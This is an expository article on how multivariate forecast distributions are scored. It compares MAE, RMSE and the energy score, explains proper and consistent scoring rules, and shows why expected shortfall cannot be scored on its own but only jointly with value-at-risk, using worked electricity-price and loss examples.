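# Scoring multivariate forecast distributions: expected shortfall, the energy score, MAE and RMSE

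## What a multivariate forecast contains and what a score does

A multivariate forecast is a probability distribution for several quantities at once, such as tomorrow's 24 hourly electricity prices or next week's returns on eight assets. It describes the likely values of each quantity and how the quantities move together. The mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean square error (RMSE) measure forecast quality by how far one point taken from the distribution lies from the outcome, while the energy score compares the whole distribution with the outcome. Expected shortfall, a risk measure from finance, is the average loss in the worst share of cases, for instance the worst 2.5%, and people exposed to those losses want a forecast that estimates it accurately.

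The best forecast can depend on which of these measures is used. *Online Multivariate Regularized Distributional Regression for High-dimensional Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (Hirsch, 2025) compares sixteen models on German day-ahead prices over 1,831 days. Regression models with a fairly simple error distribution had the lowest MAE and RMSE. Models that first forecast each hour separately and then modelled the dependence between hours had the lowest energy score. Models that fitted the 24-dimensional distribution in a single step had the best log score, a penalty that falls as the forecast gives more probability density to the prices that occurred.

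Expected shortfall can favour yet another forecast. Kley-Holsteg (2026), in *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems*, planned the pumps of a German water supplier from forecasts of 1,000 scenarios, and had to cut these to five so that the optimisation was tractable. The selection method kept the five as close as possible to the full distribution, as measured by a distance closely related to the energy score. But the pump schedule limited expected shortfall, which depends on the tails, and randomly picked scenarios were surprisingly competitive there.

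So the ranking depends on which features of the joint distribution a measure is sensitive to. A very small forecast is enough to show these features.

### A joint forecast as a table

Forecasting models usually produce a joint forecast as a table of simulated vectors, with one scenario per row and one component per column. Hirsch drew 2,500 rows of 24 prices for each day. *From point forecasts to multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Grothe, Kächele and Krüger, 2022) gives a toy example with seven rows and four columns, one for each hour. The right-hand column of the table below shows the sum of each row.

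| Scenario | 00:00 | 06:00 | 12:00 | 18:00 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 31.6 | 27.2 | 36.5 | 101.4 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 39.0 | 44.4 | 57.0 | 170.7 |
| 3 | 37.0 | 45.7 | 74.6 | 74.2 | 231.5 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 21.7 | 37.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 |
| 5 | 23.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 | 64.4 | 197.8 |
| 6 | 54.5 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 50.5 | 239.4 |
| 7 | 44.5 | 59.7 | 50.9 | 43.9 | 199.0 |

Each row has probability 1/7. Each column is a marginal distribution. The midnight price, for example, ranges from 6.1 to 54.5 with a median of 30.3, regardless of prices later in the day. The column averages form the mean vector, (30.3, 45.7, 50.9, 50.5).

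The dependence between hours comes from which values share a row. Scenarios with a low midnight price tend to have a low morning price too (the correlation between those two columns is 0.86), while the midnight and 18:00 prices are more weakly correlated, at 0.40. Reshuffling the entries within each column changes only this dependence and leaves all four marginals and the mean vector the same.

Such a reshuffle changes the spread of the total. A buyer who takes one unit of electricity in each of the four hours pays between 101.4 and 239.4, with a mean of 177.3 and a standard deviation of about 52. If the four prices were independent, with the same marginals, the bill would still have a mean of 177.3, but its standard deviation would drop to about 30, because low prices in some hours would often partly offset high prices in others.

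Grothe and colleagues built their table from the two ingredients separately. They first took seven evenly spaced quantiles for each hour from the errors of past point forecasts. Then they looked at how the hours ranked together on seven past days. On the first day, the four hours had ranks 1, 2, 1 and 2, counting from the lowest, so the first scenario combines the lowest midnight quantile with the second-lowest 06:00 quantile, and so on. Meteorologists call this the Schaake shuffle.

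A joint density always splits in this way, by a result known as Sklar's theorem. Huk, Wang and Bresar (2026), in *Probabilistic Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Diffusion Copulas*, use it to forecast the returns of nine cryptocurrencies:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_d) = p_1(y_1)\cdots p_d(y_d)\cdot c(u_1,\dots,u_d), \qquad u_i = F_i(y_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is the marginal density of component $i$, and $u_i$ is the position of $y_i$ within its marginal distribution $F_i$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last factor, the copula density $c$, describes all the dependence between components. It equals 1 everywhere when the components are independent. Some forecasters assume independence between some of the components. For example, Kley-Holsteg found little correlation between the errors for water demand and electricity prices, and so paired demand scenarios with price scenarios without modelling dependence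 between them.

When variables are dependent, a forecast that treats them as independent can give intervals for their sum that miss far too often. Grothe and colleagues forecast the price of a typical commercial load profile, a weighted sum of the day's 24 hourly prices, for Germany in 2016 and 2017. Their intervals should have contained the realised price on 93.33% of days. They did so on 93.27% of days when the forecast modelled the dependence between hours, and on 54.81% when it used the same marginals but assumed independence.

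Yet the two forecasts had the same average continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), 3.297. The CRPS is a penalty for one-dimensional forecast distributions, so it has to be computed for each hour separately. Their energy scores were different, at 19.84 and 20.40, but the gap was under 3% despite the size of the failure. Hirsch points out that most earlier work on multivariate electricity price forecasts reported the CRPS and no multivariate score. These two forecasts would have been rated equally good in such an evaluation.

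### Functionals, scoring functions and scoring rules

A functional is a number or vector computed from a distribution. Examples are the mean vector and the probability that some hour's price exceeds 70, which is one in seven in the table because only scenario 3 has such a price. Expected shortfall is another. For the buyer's bill, the average over the worst two-sevenths of cases is (239.4 + 231.5)/2 = 235.45.

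A scoring function $s(x, y)$ takes a forecast $x$ of a functional and the outcome $y$, and returns a penalty. If the midnight price is 40, the forecast of 30.3 has an absolute error of 9.7 and a squared error of 94.09. A scoring rule $S(F, y)$ also returns a penalty, but takes the whole forecast distribution $F$ instead of $x$. The log score, the CRPS and the energy score are scoring rules. They differ in how much of a joint forecast they evaluate at once. For example, *Two-stage Odd Residual Flows for Mean-Preserving Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports the CRPS, which it computes for one entry of the forecast grid at a time, and adds the energy score to assess the grid jointly.

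A penalty has to fit the functional. A scoring function is consistent for a functional $T$ if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true value of $T$. In symbols, when the outcome $Y$ really follows the distribution $G$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,s(T(G), Y) \le \mathbb{E}\,s(x, Y) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

A scoring function is strictly consistent for a functional, such as the mean, if every forecast other than that functional has a worse expected score. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. According to *Coherence and elicitability* (2013), there are realistic examples in which an unsuitable scoring function ranks skilful forecasts below an ignorant one that predicts no change. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) recommends telling forecasters in advance either which scoring function will apply or which functional to report.

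A functional is elicitable if a strictly consistent scoring function exists for it. The mean is elicitable, and squared error is the usual scoring function for it. Expected shortfall is not elicitable on its own, which makes forecasts of it difficult to score.

For scoring rules the corresponding requirement is that they be proper. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the guide to a Python package, defines this as

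$$\mathbb{E}\,S(G, Y) \le \mathbb{E}\,S(F, Y) \quad \text{for every } F,$$

again with $Y$ following $G$. A forecaster who believes $G$ then has nothing to gain by reporting anything else. The rule is strictly proper if only $G$ itself attains the minimum.

An example shows what can go wrong without this property. Suppose a price spike has a true probability of 10% each day, and three forecasters announce 1%, 10% and 25% every day. The outcome is 1 for a spike and 0 otherwise. The table gives each forecaster's expected penalty under three rules: the absolute difference between probability and outcome, the squared difference (the Brier score), and the log score, which for a yes-or-no event is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

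| Forecast | Absolute difference | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| 10% (true) | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 25% | 0.300 | 0.113 | 0.398 |

The absolute difference is improper. Under it, the 1% forecaster scores much better than the one who knows the true probability, and a constant forecast of 0% would score better still. The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper, and the true forecast ranks first under each.

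However, they disagree about second place. The Brier score ranks 1% second and the log score ranks 25% second, because the log score heavily penalises a forecaster for nearly ruling out something that then happens. These are expected values, so more data would not resolve the disagreement. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) reports, citing work by Patton, that the order of two imperfect forecasts can likewise depend on which strictly consistent scoring function is used, even with unlimited data. Propriety guarantees that the true distribution cannot lose on average, but not that two wrong forecasts will keep the same order under every score, and in practice all the forecasts in a comparison are wrong to some degree. That is probably the main reason each of Hirsch's three families of models came first on at least one measure.

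A proper rule can also give a wrong forecast the same expected score as the correct one. The average of the 24 hourly CRPS values is proper for a joint forecast but not strictly proper, because any two forecasts with the same marginals get the same score, as happened with the load profile. The energy score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, so any error in the dependence raises its expected value, though strict propriety does not determine by how much.

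### Why one case proves little

A forecast is a distribution, but each day gives only one outcome to compare it with. If the four prices in the toy example totaled 105, they would be far below the forecast mean of 177.3. That would hardly count against the forecast, because two of its seven scenarios total about 101, but it would not confirm the forecast either.

Luck can also favour the worse forecaster. On a day with a spike, the forecaster who announced 25% gets a Brier score of 0.5625 and the one who announced the true 10% gets 0.81. This happens on one day in ten. On the other nine the scores are 0.0625 and 0.01, and over a long run the better forecast comes out ahead. Evaluations therefore use the average score over $n$ cases,

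$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(F_i, y_i),$$

which pairs each day's forecast $F_i$ with that day's outcome $y_i$. The forecast may change from day to day. The average still estimates the expected penalty of the forecasting method, provided the cases are numerous and not too alike.

A difference in average scores can be too small to rank two models reliably. In the cryptocurrency comparison by Huk and colleagues, their own model has the lowest RMSE, 0.003137 against 0.003140 for the runner-up, a gap of about 0.1%. The runner-up has the lower MAE, 0.002141 against 0.002155, a gap of about 0.7%. These gaps may reflect a true difference in what the two models do well, but the 0.1% lead could easily reverse on another stretch of data. Hirsch adds a Diebold–Mariano test, as do Grothe and colleagues, to check whether the average difference between two series of scores is distinguishable from zero.

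### Two quantities called ES

The abbreviation ES can mean different things in forecasting and finance. *When to Trust Memory* (2026), on forecasting across space and time, lists MAE, RMSE and "Energy Score (ES)" among its metrics. In finance, ES normally stands for expected shortfall, as in Acerbi and Tasche's 2002 paper *On the coherence of expected shortfall*.

Expected shortfall is computed from a distribution alone, without an outcome. The 235.45 computed above is the buyer's risk according to the forecast, and it would be the same if the forecast were badly wrong. A low expected shortfall therefore indicates low forecast risk, but not a good forecast. The energy score is computed from both a forecast and an outcome, and a low average means the forecasts fitted what happened.

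The phrase "minimise ES" can refer to expected shortfall or the energy score. In finance, it means choosing a portfolio whose worst losses are small. In *Assessing the Performance–Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, Lettner, El Ashhab and colleagues (2026) minimise the energy score to train a neural network that forecasts 24 hourly prices.

Kley-Holsteg's waterworks study uses both the energy score and expected shortfall. The energy score, printed as ES in the same table as MAE and RMSE, is used to evaluate the forecasts. Expected shortfall, under its other common name, conditional value-at-risk, is used to choose the pump schedule, which minimises an equal mix of the expected cost and the average cost in the worst 20% of cases. Because both quantities are commonly abbreviated ES, writing their names out in full avoids confusion.

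Some finance texts work with profits, so their worst cases are large negative numbers. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes that some scoring rules in the literature are to be minimised and others maximised. From here on, losses are positive, so a portfolio return of −3% is a loss of 3%. A lower score is always better.

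## How MAE and RMSE score a multivariate forecast

To apply MAE or RMSE to a joint forecast, an evaluator must first reduce it to one number per component, usually the mean or median of each marginal distribution. For the toy table of four hourly prices, the mean and median both give (30.3, 45.7, 50.9, 50.5), because each column is almost symmetric around its middle value.

If the prices turn out to be 40, 50, 45 and 70, the forecast misses them by 9.7, 4.3, 5.9 and 19.5. The average of these absolute errors, the MAE, is 9.85. The average squared error is 131.9, and its square root, the RMSE, is 11.5. Squaring gives large errors more influence, so the 18:00 price contributes about half of the total absolute error but 72% of the total squared error.

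For $n$ cases and $d$ components, with $x_{ij}$ the point forecast and $y_{ij}$ the outcome for component $j$ in case $i$, the formulas are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{nd}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d}|x_{ij}-y_{ij}|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{nd}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(x_{ij}-y_{ij})^2}.$$

In *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction*, Uniejewski and Ziel (2025) computed MAE and RMSE for forecasts of the 24 hourly German electricity prices over 2,195 days. Their best model had an MAE of 12.45 and an RMSE of 22.75 euros per megawatt-hour. RMSE equals MAE if all errors have the same size, and otherwise it is larger. If the errors were normally distributed with mean zero and a constant spread, RMSE would be about 1.25 times MAE. Here it is 1.83 times MAE, so a fairly small number of very large errors must account for much of the RMSE.

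### Pooling order, units and scale

The order of averaging doesn't affect MAE as long as every case has the same number of components, but it does affect RMSE because of the square root. Uniejewski and Ziel compute an RMSE for each day, square it, average over the days and take the square root, which gives the formula above. Other evaluators average the daily RMSEs directly.

The two versions of RMSE can rank models differently. Suppose model A has daily RMSEs of 10 and 30, and model B has 21 on both days. Averaging the daily RMSEs gives 20 for A and 21 for B, so A ranks first. Averaging the daily mean squared errors and then taking the root gives 22.4 for A and 21 for B, so B ranks first.

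Weather forecasters use both conventions. The first version of WeatherBench, a benchmark for global weather models, averaged over time outside the root. *WeatherBench 2* (2023) moved this average inside, in line with the World Meteorological Organization, and found that the results differed by less than 2% on average. *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models* (2025) still averages outside the root. Even a difference this small can matter, because many of the gaps between competing models are also small.

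When the components of a forecast measure different things, the choice of units can change which model scores better. Suppose a joint forecast covers electricity demand and price. Model A misses demand by 1,000 megawatts and the price by 20 euros, and model B misses them by 1,100 megawatts and 5 euros. The MAE is 510 for A and 552.5 for B. With demand in gigawatts, it is 10.5 for A and 3.05 for B, so the ranking reverses. Moving the zero point of a scale doesn't change the score. *Smoothness Errors in Dynamics Models and How to Avoid Them* (2026) points out that temperature forecasts have the same RMSE in kelvin and in degrees Celsius.

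A common remedy is to divide each component's errors by a typical size for that component. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark for pretrained forecasting models, standardises each series before computing RMSE. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) defines the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) as the MAE divided by the average absolute change from one period to the next in past data. For seasonal data, *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) uses the change from one season to the next instead. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) applies the same idea to squared errors, averaging first over the forecast horizon within each series and then across series. All these denominators come from past data, so a short or unusually calm history can distort them.

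Another option is to divide the model's error by that of a simple baseline forecast for the same days. Uniejewski and Ziel's baseline, which repeats the price from the same hour one week earlier, has an MAE of 30.66. Their best model's MAE is about 0.4 times that.

The order of the steps also matters when a model's error is divided by a baseline's. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026), a live comparison of day-ahead forecasts for European power markets, adds up the errors over all days before dividing. Suppose the baseline's errors on two days are 1 and 20, and a model's are 3 and 10. The ratio of the sums is 13/21, or 0.62, so the model's total error is 38% lower than the baseline's. Because the baseline was nearly right on the first day, the average of the daily ratios is 1.75, which would make the model look 75% worse.

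Genov and colleagues combine the ratios of several series using the geometric mean, so that halving the error on one series and doubling it on another cancel out. *fev-bench* (2025) gives another reason to use the geometric mean, which is that the ranking does not depend on the baseline, because a different baseline would multiply every model's result by the same factor. Extreme ratios are an exception because the benchmark caps them.

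### Why absolute error rewards the median and squared error the mean

Let $\mu$ be the mean of the outcome $Y$. Writing $x-Y$ as $(x-\mu)+(\mu-Y)$ and squaring gives

$$\mathbb{E}(x-Y)^2 = (x-\mu)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(Y),$$

because the cross term $2(x-\mu)\,\mathbb{E}(\mu-Y)$ is zero. The forecaster has no influence on the variance, so the expected squared error is lowest at $x=\mu$.

For absolute error, consider what happens when the forecaster raises $x$ by a small amount $\delta$. The error grows by $\delta$ for every outcome below $x$ and shrinks by $\delta$ for every outcome above it. For a continuous distribution, the expected error therefore changes by about

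$$\delta\,[\,P(Y<x)-P(Y>x)\,].$$

Raising a forecast reduces its expected absolute error while more than half of the probability lies above the forecast, and increases the error once more than half lies below. The median therefore minimizes expected absolute error.

The two targets differ when a distribution is skewed. If the highest 12:00 price in the toy table were 144.6 instead of 74.6, the median for that hour would still be 50.9, but the mean would rise from 50.9 to 60.9.

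Both measures add up terms that each involve only one component, so a forecaster can minimise them one component at a time. The vector of marginal medians minimises MAE and the vector of marginal means minimises RMSE, regardless of how the components depend on each other.

This is not true of the RMSE that averages daily roots. Each day's root is proportional to the Euclidean distance between the forecast and outcome vectors. The vector that minimises the expected distance is a multivariate median, by the usual definition in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, and it generally differs from both the mean vector and the vector of marginal medians. With one component, this version of RMSE equals MAE. The pooling order can therefore change which forecast is best, as well as the scores themselves.

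Means also have a practical advantage over medians because they add up. Suppose two hourly prices are independent, and each is 0 with probability 60% and 100 with probability 40%. Both medians are 0, but the median of the total is 100. Each mean is 40, and the mean of the total is 80.

### Gneiting's simulation

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, the statistician Tilmann Gneiting shows how badly a mismatch between forecast and penalty can mislead. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values $Y_t$ of a volatile asset from the model

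$$Y_t = Z_t^2, \qquad Z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_t^2), \qquad \sigma_t^2 = 0.05 + 0.75\,\sigma_{t-1}^2 + 0.20\,Y_{t-1}.$$

Most values are small and a few are very large, and turbulent days tend to follow one another. In the simulation, the statistician knows $\sigma_t^2$, the true mean of $Y_t$, and forecasts it every day. The optimist always forecasts 5 and the pessimist 0.05.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
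|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | $\sigma_t^2$ | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 |

The pessimist, who knows nothing about the asset, has the lowest absolute error because $Y_t$ is skewed. $Y_t$ falls below its mean whenever $Z_t$ lies within one standard deviation of zero, so the statistician's forecast is too high on 68% of days. The pessimist's error is almost equal to $Y_t$, which averages about 1 in the long run, so the pessimist's MAE is just below 1.

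The statistician can lower the absolute error to 0.86, clearly below the pessimist's, by reporting the median, $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$. This only requires knowing in advance which penalty will be used. The mean remains the best forecast under squared error. By the decomposition above, the median's squared error would be roughly 5.8, so no single forecast is best on both measures.

Percentage errors make the problem worse. Absolute percentage error divides each error by the outcome, which gives small outcomes so much weight that very low forecasts score best. Under this measure, the pessimist's average penalty is about one-eighteenth of the statistician's. Dividing by a constant fixed in advance, as MASE does, keeps the median as the best forecast. But averaging the daily ratios of the forecast's error to a baseline's error has the same flaw as percentage errors, because the baseline's error also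 depends on that day's outcome.

### Medians and means in current comparisons

The choice between median and mean does not always matter. Diebold and Shin (2016) show in *Assessing Point Forecast Accuracy by Stochastic Error Distance* that MAE and RMSE rank models identically when all errors are normally distributed with mean zero, since both are then proportional to the standard deviation. Bias alone can make the rankings differ. For example, normal errors with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.5 have a lower RMSE than normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (0.94 against 1), but a higher MAE (0.82 against 0.80). Diebold and Shin suspect that disagreements are more pronounced with skewed or heavy-tailed errors, which are common in electricity prices.

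In EnergyBench, Genov and colleagues run each model every day, half an hour before the market closes, to forecast the next day's prices, wind and solar output, and demand in six European zones. The point forecast is the median for most of the foundation models, which are large models pretrained on many time series. It is the mean for Google's TimesFM models and for models fitted with the machine-learning library LightGBM. Genov and colleagues rank the models by absolute error, acknowledge that this favours the median, and also publish RMSE.

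The table shows two pairs of models, all with access to weather forecasts. Each pair has results for the same number of races, where a race is one day of one series, such as Belgian wind. The errors are relative to a baseline that repeats last week's values.

| Model | Reports | Races | Relative MAE | Relative RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0-gamma | median | 390 | 0.275 | 0.311 |
| LightGBM, trained on two years | mean | 390 | 0.293 | 0.314 |
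| Chronos-2 | median | 525 | 0.295 | 0.329 |
| TimesFM 3.0 | mean | 525 | 0.282 | 0.307 |

LightGBM's error is 6.5% higher than t0-gamma's on MAE but only 1% higher on RMSE. TimesFM 3.0 leads Chronos-2 by 4% on MAE and 7% on RMSE. In each pair, the model that reports the mean does relatively better on RMSE, as the theory predicts. Without the weather data, Chronos-2 is slightly ahead of TimesFM 3.0 on MAE (0.571 against 0.578) and slightly behind on RMSE (0.609 against 0.608), but gaps this small could easily be due to chance. The models differ in many other ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the reported functional.

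*QuitoBench* (2026) finds larger shifts in ranking when it compares ten models on traffic data from the payment platform Alipay. The model with the lowest absolute error also had the lowest squared error in only 54.4% of 232,200 test instances. Chronos-2 fell from second place under absolute error to fifth under squared error, and iTransformer, a neural network trained on the Alipay data, rose from sixth to third. *QuitoBench* attributes such shifts to squared error being more sensitive to large errors.

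The target of each model may be part of the explanation. All five networks trained on the Alipay data minimised squared error, and none lost places under that measure, whereas all three foundation models did. However, TimesFM 2.5, one of the three, fell from third to sixth even though TimesFM models report a mean, according to Genov and colleagues. It probably also matters whether a model was trained on similar data and which penalty was used in training.

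*Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (Stylpnopoulos, Browell and colleagues, 2026) gives a closer comparison. It forecasts the price that British electricity traders pay for deviating from their contracted volumes, using one regression model fitted to the mean and another fitted to the median. In one of two training set-ups, the median model had the lower MAE an hour ahead, 39.0 against 39.3, and the mean model had the lower RMSE, 53.0 against 53.7. In the other set-up, the median model scored better on both measures. A real difference in quality between two models can outweigh the effect of fitting one to the mean and the other to the median.

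A forecaster with a simulated forecast distribution can use a different point forecast for each metric. *From Jumps to Signatures* (2026), which forecasts the waiting times between events, uses the median of the simulated values to compute MAE and their mean to compute mean squared error. Both come from the same simulations, so using both takes almost no extra computation.

The forecast has to be reduced to a point before the error is computed. *From Jumps to Signatures* also gives a formula that instead averages the absolute errors of all the simulated values. For the midnight column of the toy table and an outcome of 40, this gives 15.1 instead of 9.7. This average penalises a forecast for its spread even when the spread is right, and a forecaster could lower the expected score by replacing every simulated value with the median.

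### What both measures leave out

Replacing each of the seven rows of the toy table with the mean vector would leave MAE and RMSE the same apart from rounding, even though the new forecast would show no uncertainty in the prices. *Foundation Model Forecasts* notes that such measures give no information about a forecast's uncertainty.

A forecast's tails can also be wrong without affecting its MAE or RMSE. If the highest midnight price in the table were 154.5 instead of 54.5, the median would not change, and neither would an MAE based on it. The mean would rise by 14.3, so the RMSE would change. But if the lowest price were also 100 lower, making it negative as electricity prices sometimes are, the mean and RMSE would return to their original values.

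Errors in the dependence do not affect MAE or RMSE. The two load-profile forecasts by Grothe and colleagues differed only in dependence, so they have the same hourly MAE and RMSE. They would also have the same RMSE on the total bill, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means under any dependence.

These omissions matter whenever a decision depends on more than the mean. Uniejewski and Ziel give an example with residual load, the demand left after subtracting wind and solar output. Its expected value is 30 gigawatts, and at that load the supply curve gives a price of 92 euros. But the curve is steep at high loads, so the expected price is about 122 euros. Even a perfect forecast of the mean load would lead to the wrong expected price.

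The mean vector may also be an outcome that is very unlikely to occur. If half of the scenarios put a storm in the north and half put it in the south, their mean shows moderate rain in both places. *WeatherBench 2* includes the average of 50 simulated weather forecasts among the forecasts it compares, and notes that this average is unrealistic but often scores very well. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) explains that this happens because the conditional mean has the best RMSE. For rainfall, RMSE favours unrealistically smooth forecasts so strongly that the European weather centre ECMWF and the World Meteorological Organization use a different score, based on whether a day is dry, lightly wet or very wet.

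RMSE can still help to check the spread. *WeatherBench 2* divides the typical spread of the simulated forecasts by the RMSE of their mean. A ratio well below 1 indicates that the forecasts are overconfident, and a ratio well above 1 indicates that they are too wide. The test is rough because too much spread on some days can offset too little on others, and it does not check the dependence between variables.

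### When a point forecast is enough

MAE and RMSE are easy to compute because they need only one value per component, and they apply even to forecasters who publish no distribution. In EnergyBench, every model has to supply a point forecast but quantiles are optional, so MAE can be computed for every model. The results are also easy to interpret. An MAE of 12.45 means the forecasts were off by 12.45 euros per megawatt-hour on average, and *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) lists this direct interpretation as a particular strength of MAE.

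Researchers disagree about whether to prioritize MAE or RMSE. Diebold and Shin argue for MAE. They compare the cumulative distribution of a model's errors with that of a perfect forecast, which jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and prove that the area between the two curves equals the expected absolute error. Expected squared error weights this area by twice the size of the error, and they see little reason to do this beyond mathematical convenience. Uniejewski and Ziel prioritize RMSE because the mean is usually the quantity of interest in electricity markets.

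The case for RMSE is stronger when amounts have to be added up. The buyer in the toy example can budget for the expected bill of 177.3 by adding the four hourly means, without knowing their spread or dependence, so RMSE is an appropriate way to compare forecasts for this purpose. MAE suits someone who has to commit to a single number for each hour and loses the same amount per unit of error in either direction. If the loss per unit differs between directions, the best forecast is a quantile other than the median.

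## Expected shortfall and how a forecast of it is scored

Value-at-risk is a quantile, the loss that a portfolio exceeds with a small probability $\tau$, called the tail share. With $\tau = 2.5\%$, losses should exceed the value-at-risk on about one day in forty. Expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst share $\tau$ of cases.

Suppose a forecast for tomorrow consists of ten equally likely losses, in percent of a portfolio's value, where negative losses are gains:

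$$-3,\; -2,\; -1,\; -1,\; 0,\; 1,\; 1,\; 2,\; 4,\; 9.$$

For a tail share of 20%, the value-at-risk is 2, because two of the ten losses are larger, and the expected shortfall is (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5. A tail share of 25% covers two and a half losses. The value-at-risk is still 2, and the expected shortfall includes half of the probability of that loss:

$$\frac{0.10\cdot 9+0.10\cdot 4+0.05\cdot 2}{0.25}=5.6.$$

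*Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes this as splitting the "atom" of probability at the value-at-risk. Leaving out the loss of 2 entirely would give an average of 6.5, and including its full probability would give 5.

For a general loss $L$, let $v_u$ be the value-at-risk for tail share $u$. The definitions are

$$v_u=\min\{x: P(L\le x)\ge 1-u\},\qquad e_\tau=\frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau v_u\,du.$$

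The expected shortfall $e_\tau$ is thus the average of the value-at-risk $v_u$ over all tail shares $u$ up to $\tau$. In the list, $v_u$ is 9 for tail shares below 10%, 4 from 10% to 20%, and 2 from 20% to 25%, which gives the weights used above. For a continuous distribution, expected shortfall is the mean of the losses beyond the value-at-risk.

If the largest loss in the list were 19 instead of 9, the value-at-risk would stay at 2, but the expected shortfall would rise from 5.6 to 9.6. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) lists this sensitivity to the severity of extreme losses as an advantage of expected shortfall. It also makes expected shortfall harder to estimate, because a few rare losses determine much of its value.

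### Both numbers from one minimisation

Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a method that yields both quantities at once. It rests on the formula

$$e_\tau=\min_x\left\{x+\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}(L-x)_+\right\},$$

where $(L-x)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds $x$, or zero if it does not. The table evaluates the expression in braces for the ten losses and a tail share of 25%.

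| $x$ | Average excess over $x$ | $x$ + average excess / 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 6.0 |

The expression is smallest at the value-at-risk, 2, where it equals the expected shortfall, 5.6. Raising $x$ by a small amount $\delta$ increases the first term by $\delta$ and reduces the second by $\delta\,P(L>x)/\tau$, so the expression falls while the probability of a loss above $x$ is greater than $\tau$. It stops falling at the value-at-risk. There, the second term is the average distance between the value-at-risk and the losses in the worst share, so the two terms add up to the mean of those losses.

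An investor who wants a portfolio with a low expected shortfall can minimise over $x$ and the portfolio weights together. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the theory to lists of scenarios like the one above. With such lists, large problems can be solved in practice by linear programming.

The formula also contains a scoring function. For a single loss $L$, multiplying the expression by $\tau$ gives

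$$\tau x+(L-x)_+,$$

which is the quantile score, apart from a term that does not depend on the forecast. In the usual version, each unit by which the forecast is too high costs $\tau$, and each unit by which it is too low costs $1-\tau$. The forecast with the lowest expected score is the value-at-risk, which is therefore elicitable.

Expected shortfall is the value of this minimum, not the forecast that attains it, just as variance is the minimum value of expected squared error. A scoring function rewards the forecast that attains the minimum, so neither of these two scores rewards a correct forecast of the minimum value. No other scoring function does so for expected shortfall either.

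### Why expected shortfall cannot be scored alone

The proof uses two portfolios and a tail share of one half. Portfolio A loses 1 for certain. Portfolio B loses 2 with probability 1/4 and otherwise loses nothing, so the worst half of its outcomes is split equally between losses of 2 and 0. Both portfolios have an expected shortfall of 1.

Now let a fair coin decide which of the two portfolios an investor holds. The investor loses 2 with probability 1/8, 1 with probability 1/2 and nothing with probability 3/8. The worst half of cases contains all the 2s and enough of the 1s to fill it up, so the expected shortfall is

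$$\frac{\tfrac18\cdot 2+\tfrac38\cdot 1}{\tfrac12}=1.25.$$

Suppose that some scoring function $s$ were strictly consistent for expected shortfall. A forecast of 1 would then have a lower expected score than a forecast of 1.25 under both portfolios:

$$\mathbb{E}_A\,s(1,L)<\mathbb{E}_A\,s(1.25,L),\qquad \mathbb{E}_B\,s(1,L)<\mathbb{E}_B\,s(1.25,L).$$

The expected score under the coin toss is the average of the expected scores under A and B. A forecast of 1 would therefore also beat 1.25 under the coin toss, where the true expected shortfall is 1.25. This contradicts strict consistency, so no such $s$ exists.

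*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* credits Kent Osband with the general principle that if an elicitable functional has the same value for two distributions, it must also have that value for every mixture of them. Expected shortfall does not meet this condition, either for continuous distributions or for lists of losses. It can meet it if the forecaster allows only a narrow family of distributions. For normal losses with mean zero, for example, the expected shortfall at 2.5% is always 1.19 times the value-at-risk, so scoring the value-at-risk would be enough. But this restriction rules out the differences in tail shape that expected shortfall is supposed to capture.

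In the coin-toss example, the two portfolios have different values-at-risk, 1 for A and 0 for B, so the 0s in the worst half of B drop out of the worst half of the mixture. If the values-at-risk were equal, the worst half of the mixture would combine the worst halves of A and B, and its expected shortfall would also be 1. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* describes expected shortfall as conditionally elicitable because, once the value-at-risk is fixed, expected shortfall is the mean of the losses beyond it.

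### Scoring the pair

Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that value-at-risk and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair if the loss has a finite mean and a unique quantile at the chosen level. Acerbi and Székely had proposed a joint score in 2014, but it works only if expected shortfall stays below a fixed multiple of value-at-risk. They had also shown only that the true pair locally minimizes the expected score.

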